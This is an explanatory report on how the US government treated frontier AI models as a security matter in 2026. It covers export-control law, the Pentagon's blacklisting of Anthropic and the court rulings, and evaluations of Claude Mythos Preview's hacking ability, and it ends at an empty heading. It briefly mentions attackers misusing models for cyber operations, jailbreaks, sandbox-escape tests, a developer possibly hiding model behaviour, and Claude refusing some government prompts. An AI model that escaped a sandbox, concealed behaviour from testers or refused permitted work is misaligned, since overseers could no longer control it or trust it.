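# Frontier AI models as a US national security matter: the missing federal rule and how companies prepare for restrictions on models and staff

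## Why AI models became a security question, and which laws the government can use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and sell access to them for programming, research, writing and office work. During 2026 the US government began to treat them as national security assets, much as it already treated advanced computer chips. It wanted to limit who abroad could use them and to ensure that its own armed forces had access. It acted mostly through letters to individual companies, private requests and voluntary tests, and relied on general laws about exports and military purchasing.

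US policy has no agreed public definition of a frontier model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) loosely describes frontier models as "the largest and most advanced models available at any given time". The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Under its description, a frontier model in January may be ordinary by December, so any legal rule about frontier models needs either a threshold that moves with the frontier or frequent revision.

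### Model weights and hosted models

A developer first designs a model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and writes it in code. Before training, the model's output is close to meaningless. During training, the model processes large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its answers. Those learned numbers are the model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the weights are more valuable than the architecture and supporting code because the latter are often public, and a rival can reverse-engineer them more easily than it can train new weights.

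A model's weights are stored as files. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer, retrain it, and remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers accept this and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The leading American models mostly reach customers as hosted models. The customer sends a request to a server run by the developer or a cloud company, and the model computes an answer there. Only the answer is sent back, while the weights stay on the server. The developer can keep records, refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. This makes a hosted model far easier for a government to stop, since one letter to one company is enough. Hosting also makes the law harder to apply, because export control developed around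 things that cross a border, and lawyers dispute whether online access to a model is an export.

### The reasons for treating a model as a security asset

AI models became a security question because capable ones can help people carry out attacks. The 2025 framework cited a February 2024 US intelligence assessment, which warned that AI models could support powerful cyber operations and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data might supply protocols and then troubleshoot them. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a cyber operation against about thirty targets. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude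 Mythos Preview, could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own.

It is less clear how much of this danger comes from the frontier models themselves. The Chinese group had built its own scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. RUSI argues that such tooling and the operator's skill matter a great deal, and that open-weight models have closed much of the gap on tests of hacking ability. If so, limits on the closed American models address only part of the problem.

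The government would have reason to protect a model's weights from theft even if every paying customer were harmless. A developer can cut off an attacker who rents a hosted model, but not a thief who has taken the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security held that sending advanced models to any foreign destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls of its own.

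The armed forces have also come to rely on these models. RUSI mentions reports that AI models supported the US operation to extract Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela. The law firm HSF Kramer says the government wants unfettered use of AI for itself, including in warfare, while restricting foreign access to the best models. A military that plans with a commercial model depends on the supplier's terms of use, updates and spare computing power. According to the article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan in spring 2026 to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

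Finally, a model may discover something that endangers secrets, no matter who runs it. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, and HSF Kramer cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. The extreme case would be a weakness in a common encryption method, since one short result could expose the traffic of banks and governments. Secure weights and honest users don't protect against this, because the knowledge itself is dangerous. A government that wants to contain it has to restrict research and publication.

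These concerns support different policies. Fear of attackers is a reason to limit who can use the models, while military reliance is a reason to give the armed forces extensive access on easy terms. Network defenders want early access so that they can find flaws before attackers do. In 2025 BIS listed a further interest, American leadership in the industry, which it thought might require data centres abroad and good service to foreign customers. RUSI describes what happened next as securitisation, a term from security studies for when officials recast an issue as an urgent threat, which justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

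### Export licences and deemed exports

The government's broadest power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains how the act works. The act authorises the president to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List, on which every entry has a classification number. Exporters must apply for a licence before sending a listed item to a restricted destination. For some items, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect a refusal. Commerce also investigates civil and criminal violations.

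The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations define an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including a file sent over the internet. The definition also includes the "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Release includes letting the person inspect the material and talking or writing about it, so an engineer in California who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard may have exported it. Deemed exports do not include the release of object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, so a foreign employee may be free to run a program whose source code she is not allowed to read.

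A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the separate regulations on weapons are stricter because they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

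How these rules apply depends on who counts as a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the term to include any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. The definition also covers organisations.

| Person or organisation | Foreign person under the export regulations? |
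|---|---|
| US citizen, including one with a second passport | No |
| Green-card holder (lawful permanent resident) | No |
| Refugee or person with asylum in the United States | No |
| Engineer on a temporary work visa | Yes |
| Foreign student on a student visa | Yes |
| Company incorporated in the United States | No |
| Company incorporated and organised only abroad | Yes |
| Foreign government or international organisation | Yes |

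The regulations treat "foreign national" as a synonym for "foreign person", which excludes green card holders, but most people would call a French citizen with a green card a foreign national. This difference began to matter in practice on 12 June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off "any foreign national" from two of its models.

### Letters, designations and voluntary tests

A new entry on the control list binds every exporter and takes time to draft. BIS can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that it needs a licence for a named item. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), such a letter can cover specific items going to specific recipients or countries, or specific activities of US persons. The company must then obtain the authorisation the letter describes.

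An is-informed letter from BIS can require a licence for items that needed none the day before. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported that the bureau was using these letters more often to control new technology before it had finished writing rules. The lawyer complained that the items were not on the control list and that companies were being treated unequally. In 2022 the bureau sent such letters to chip companies as an interim measure before it published a general rule on chip exports to China that October. It has not published a comparable rule for frontier models.

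Letters also draw less scrutiny from Congress. Agencies must submit new rules to both houses, but the GAO decision notes an exception for rules that address one identified entity and its particular circumstances. So a letter to a single AI company would probably not have to go to Congress, even if it affected many customers.

The Pentagon has leverage over AI companies through its purchasing. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, and it can shut that supplier out of military contracts. The government can make this finding even when no export or foreign person is involved. It designated Anthropic in early 2026, after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and Anthropic sued. A designated company can still sell to the public, but RUSI argues that it has little leverage to refuse the government's other requests.

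Voluntary testing is the government's mildest tool. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests models for security risks by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed up in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the three newer participants supply versions with few or no guardrails, so testers can see what a model can do when nothing makes it refuse. A task force from several agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments, looks for dangers in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Officials have not disclosed the terms of the agreements or what they would do about a bad result. They did share one earlier CAISI evaluation, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine public benchmarks and an internal programming test.

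No law requires developers to take part in this testing. HSF Kramer doubts that they have much choice, because a developer that declines risks sudden export controls on its next release.

### Two general rules and their withdrawal

The federal government has twice written a general rule for large models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

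The second attempt was stricter. BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Besides new controls on chips, it created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. An exporter would need a licence to send weights above that threshold to any country, with a presumption of denial (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). BIS extended the control to weights that a foreign data centre produced on controlled chips, and to retrained or compressed copies.

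The exceptions, listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, were broad. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export the weights without an individual licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed 10²⁶ operations. Exempting weaker closed models made sense because restricting their weights would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. It also meant that the effective threshold would rise each time someone released a stronger open model.

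Commerce never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, it announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. But an announcement does not repeal a regulation, and the rule stayed on the books. A year later GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in force, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. So when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, a regulation on the export of model weights was still on the books, but the department had told its staff not to apply it.

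The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091.

### What is missing

The November rule is an example of a general rule. It restricts the sale of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It sets a numerical limit, names five countries where diversion is a particular risk, and gives the public 60 days to comment. Data-centre operators can use it to work out whether they need a licence. However, it covers chips and servers, and doesn't address when developers may make new frontier models available to foreign users.

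Other governments have put their powers over models in writing. RUSI points to the European Union's AI Act, which states in two published articles when the EU's AI Office may demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model. The United States has no published federal rule of this kind. Such a rule would first have to define which models it covers. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government previews of "covered frontier models", but the threshold is classified. The rule would also have to name who decides. In 2026 Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House each used its own powers, and even the November chip rule was the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule would have to state what evidence justifies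 a restriction. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this in June, when they judged the same jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, very differently. Finally, the rule would have to let developers and their customers appeal a decision about a model and set a deadline for the answer. Those who objected in 2026 either negotiated in private or went to court.

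## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and were satisfied with them for most of that time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

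The military version had looser terms than the commercial one, and officials could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and launch a strike on its own. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

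### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy and ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

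Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would not settle the matter. He also objected to the use of Claude in weapons that operate without human involvement, because it was not yet reliable enough given the possible consequences of a mistake. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied in February that the department had no interest in such weapons or in mass surveillance, which is illegal, WFMD reported. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should decide how the department could use Claude, rather than about a known plan to do either thing.

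Two incidents made this worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The second incident concerned the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and media reports said the company had raised the Maduro raid with the defence contractor Palantir. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object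 to that use of Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

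Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

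### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws and sent a letter under each, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and those differences later decided the lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of a federal agency |
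| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Required in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

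Under both laws, the official must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

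Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry would let hostile suppliers into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company to be publicly designated a supply-chain risk, according to CTV News. Section 4713, the law before the D.C. Circuit, is relatively untested, according to Whitford (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex.

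### What contractors had to do

Taken literally, Hegseth's post applied to far more than military work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, observed that under its terms a company that used Claude to run its customer service chatbot could not be a defence contractor. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this restriction.

The formal designation was much narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. An April court order quoted on longform.social confirmed that contractors could still use Claude in work for anyone other than the Pentagon.

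Many companies reacted before they knew the details. Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. One practical difficulty with banning a general-purpose model is that contractors may struggle to identify which lines of their code it wrote, even though they can list the suppliers they pay.

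Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Who should control a military tool

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a tool they depend on. Commanders need to know beforehand that the tool will work, and a company that can forbid a use takes part in military decisions without answering to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. If an officer really had to call a company for permission during an operation, the delay could lead to deaths.

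The judges who sided with the Pentagon made a more technical version of this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted that Anthropic restricts Claude not only through contract terms but also by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had refused government users more than once. The government's lawyers cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners addressed the problem. The Pentagon could keep an old version that it trusted, but that version would soon fall behind newer ones, and every new version gives Anthropic another chance to change the model's behaviour.

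Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It described its limits as a judgement about what its own product could do safely, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also said it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version, and the Pentagon chooses when to install it.

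This was a good answer to the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. Michael had raised that possibility in a court declaration on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about updates. Anthropic's answer on updates is weaker, because testers can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. However, that risk exists with every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

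The Pentagon also had a simpler remedy. It "could just stop using Claude", Lin wrote in March, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin found that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his original memo and that existing rules seemed able to address it.

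### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. According to the legal publisher Chambers, she found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, that it had probably denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond first, and that the designation probably broke the statute. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means (Lin, 2026). PBS reported that the administration then removed the labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

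On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company. From April, the section 4713 designation therefore remained in force while the other was blocked.

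Lin's final ruling on 27 August was harsher than her first. She held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The Pentagon's reasoning was a four-page memo that Michael finished after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, and the rules called for an assessment from the intelligence under secretary. Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered milder measures. Her final order permanently blocks the measures against Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

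A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department had issued the June export order against Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and requires no bad motive. He concluded that Anthropic met the definition because it shapes what Claude will do, even if its intentions were good. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion because it appears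 in a list with words such as "sabotage". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and that Congress had different threats in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

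### The agencies that kept using Anthropic's models

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. In March, Claude was reportedly the only AI system in the department's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The department was also still negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

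Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April after briefing senior officials. News reports from around mid-April, which Lin cites, said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it and that the White House budget office was preparing procedures for other agencies. NASA could use the model because the injunction had suspended the president's ban, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the section 4713 designation still applied.

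The NSA may have acted within the law. Section 4713 permits an agency to exclude a supplier but does not require it to do so in every contract, and the removal memo allowed 180 days. The NSA's decision is harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the decision. Officials may have thought a model that finds software flaws was worth the risk, because a refusal in that work does less damage than one in combat.

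### Retaliation and the price of refusing

The argument that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic rests partly on officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Lin concluded from this evidence that the government had punished the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit, which reviewed only the section 4713 designation, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term.

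Commentators have gone further than either court. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) treats the Pentagon's continued use of Claude as confirmation that Anthropic was never a risk. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* calls the label "plain old bullying". Both are inferences about what officials privately believed. The Pentagon could also have distrusted Anthropic but kept using Claude because it needed time to replace it.

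Other developers can't easily tell from this case how much a refusal would cost them. The injunction came within a month, before most of the predicted losses could occur, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. The legal risk is clearer, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading a developer can become a supply-chain risk without any ill will, just by limiting what its model will do for the military. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated.

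Refusing quietly might provoke less anger, but it would weaken a company's free-speech claim, since Lin's finding of retaliation depended on Anthropic's public statements. Signing a contract on the Pentagon's terms might not protect a company either. The government told Lin it worried that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic.

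## Claude Mythos Preview and the fear of automated hacking

On 7 April 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were pending, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. The model's skill at programming also made it good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and only the most skilled humans could do better. Anthropic feared that such a model would make attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids more frequent and more destructive. It therefore gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

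Officials took the announcement seriously. Even those who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. Finding one is different from exploiting it, which means working out how to make the program do something it shouldn't, such as crash or obey the attacker's commands. To complete an attack on an organisation, an intruder must also get into the network, move from machine to machine and reach the data or equipment, preferably before anyone notices. The evidence on Mythos Preview is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

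Most of Anthropic's launch examples involved finding flaws. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In its first progress report in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

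Most of these findings seem to be real. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May it had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities there. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious. They confirmed 91 percent as vulnerabilities, but only 62 percent as serious ones. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar pattern later in the year. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 92 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51 percent as serious.

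It is harder to show that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than earlier models did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had promised Glasswing members up to $100 million in free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it's simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The evidence better fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws,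 and that Mythos Preview probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

The advance in exploiting flaws was much clearer. Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanied the model, describes a test on an old version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had found a set of crashes in that version, and Mozilla had since fixed the underlying flaws. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts per category to turn a crash into control of the program. Mythos Preview did this reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had managed it only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. However, nearly all of the successes relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages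 from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's machine.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausibly three to thirteen). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its closest rival, was about three months ahead of that trend.

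The best public evidence on complete attacks is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a British government body, began with short puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

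A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model, with the results in AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed attacks on The Last Ones | Completed attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

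These simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started inside the network, no security staff were watching, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's system card summarises tests in which outside experts put an early version of the model in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, and it found no new way out. However, the model was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process in one attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

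### The exercise inside the US government

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner made it while arguing that the government should require powerful models to be tested before release.

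The event was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses, but some people on social media took it to mean that an AI model had hacked the NSA. An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

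Warner described completed break-ins, while the official confirmed only the discovery of flaws. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article that quoted Warner, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports. The NSA has not released its findings, so outsiders can't tell how many systems the testers tried, how much access they gave the model or whether defenders tried to stop it, all of which greatly affect the result. The exercise does show that Mythos could quickly find flaws in classified systems that their owners had missed, but it provides weaker evidence about complete attacks than the British tests do.

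### Who got access, and why the White House objected

Glasswing began with eleven partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because it had vetted the members and blocking dangerous requests would also have stopped much of their legitimate work.

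In late April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) didn't have access to Claude Mythos Preview, although other government agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, and Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do.

At the end of April, the public learned that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos. The two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the expansion would have brought the total to roughly 120, and that officials cited security and computing capacity as reasons to stop it.

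The security concern is understandable because every new member adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. The capacity concern had little to do with hackers. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. They wanted to protect the government's own use, which implied that the government had priority on a private company's servers, although no published rule gave it that priority. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was still discussing new members with the government.

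The objection did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said it had worked with the government and others for several weeks beforehand, but did not mention the earlier dispute. A week later it released two successors, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

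### Restricting the model or arming defenders

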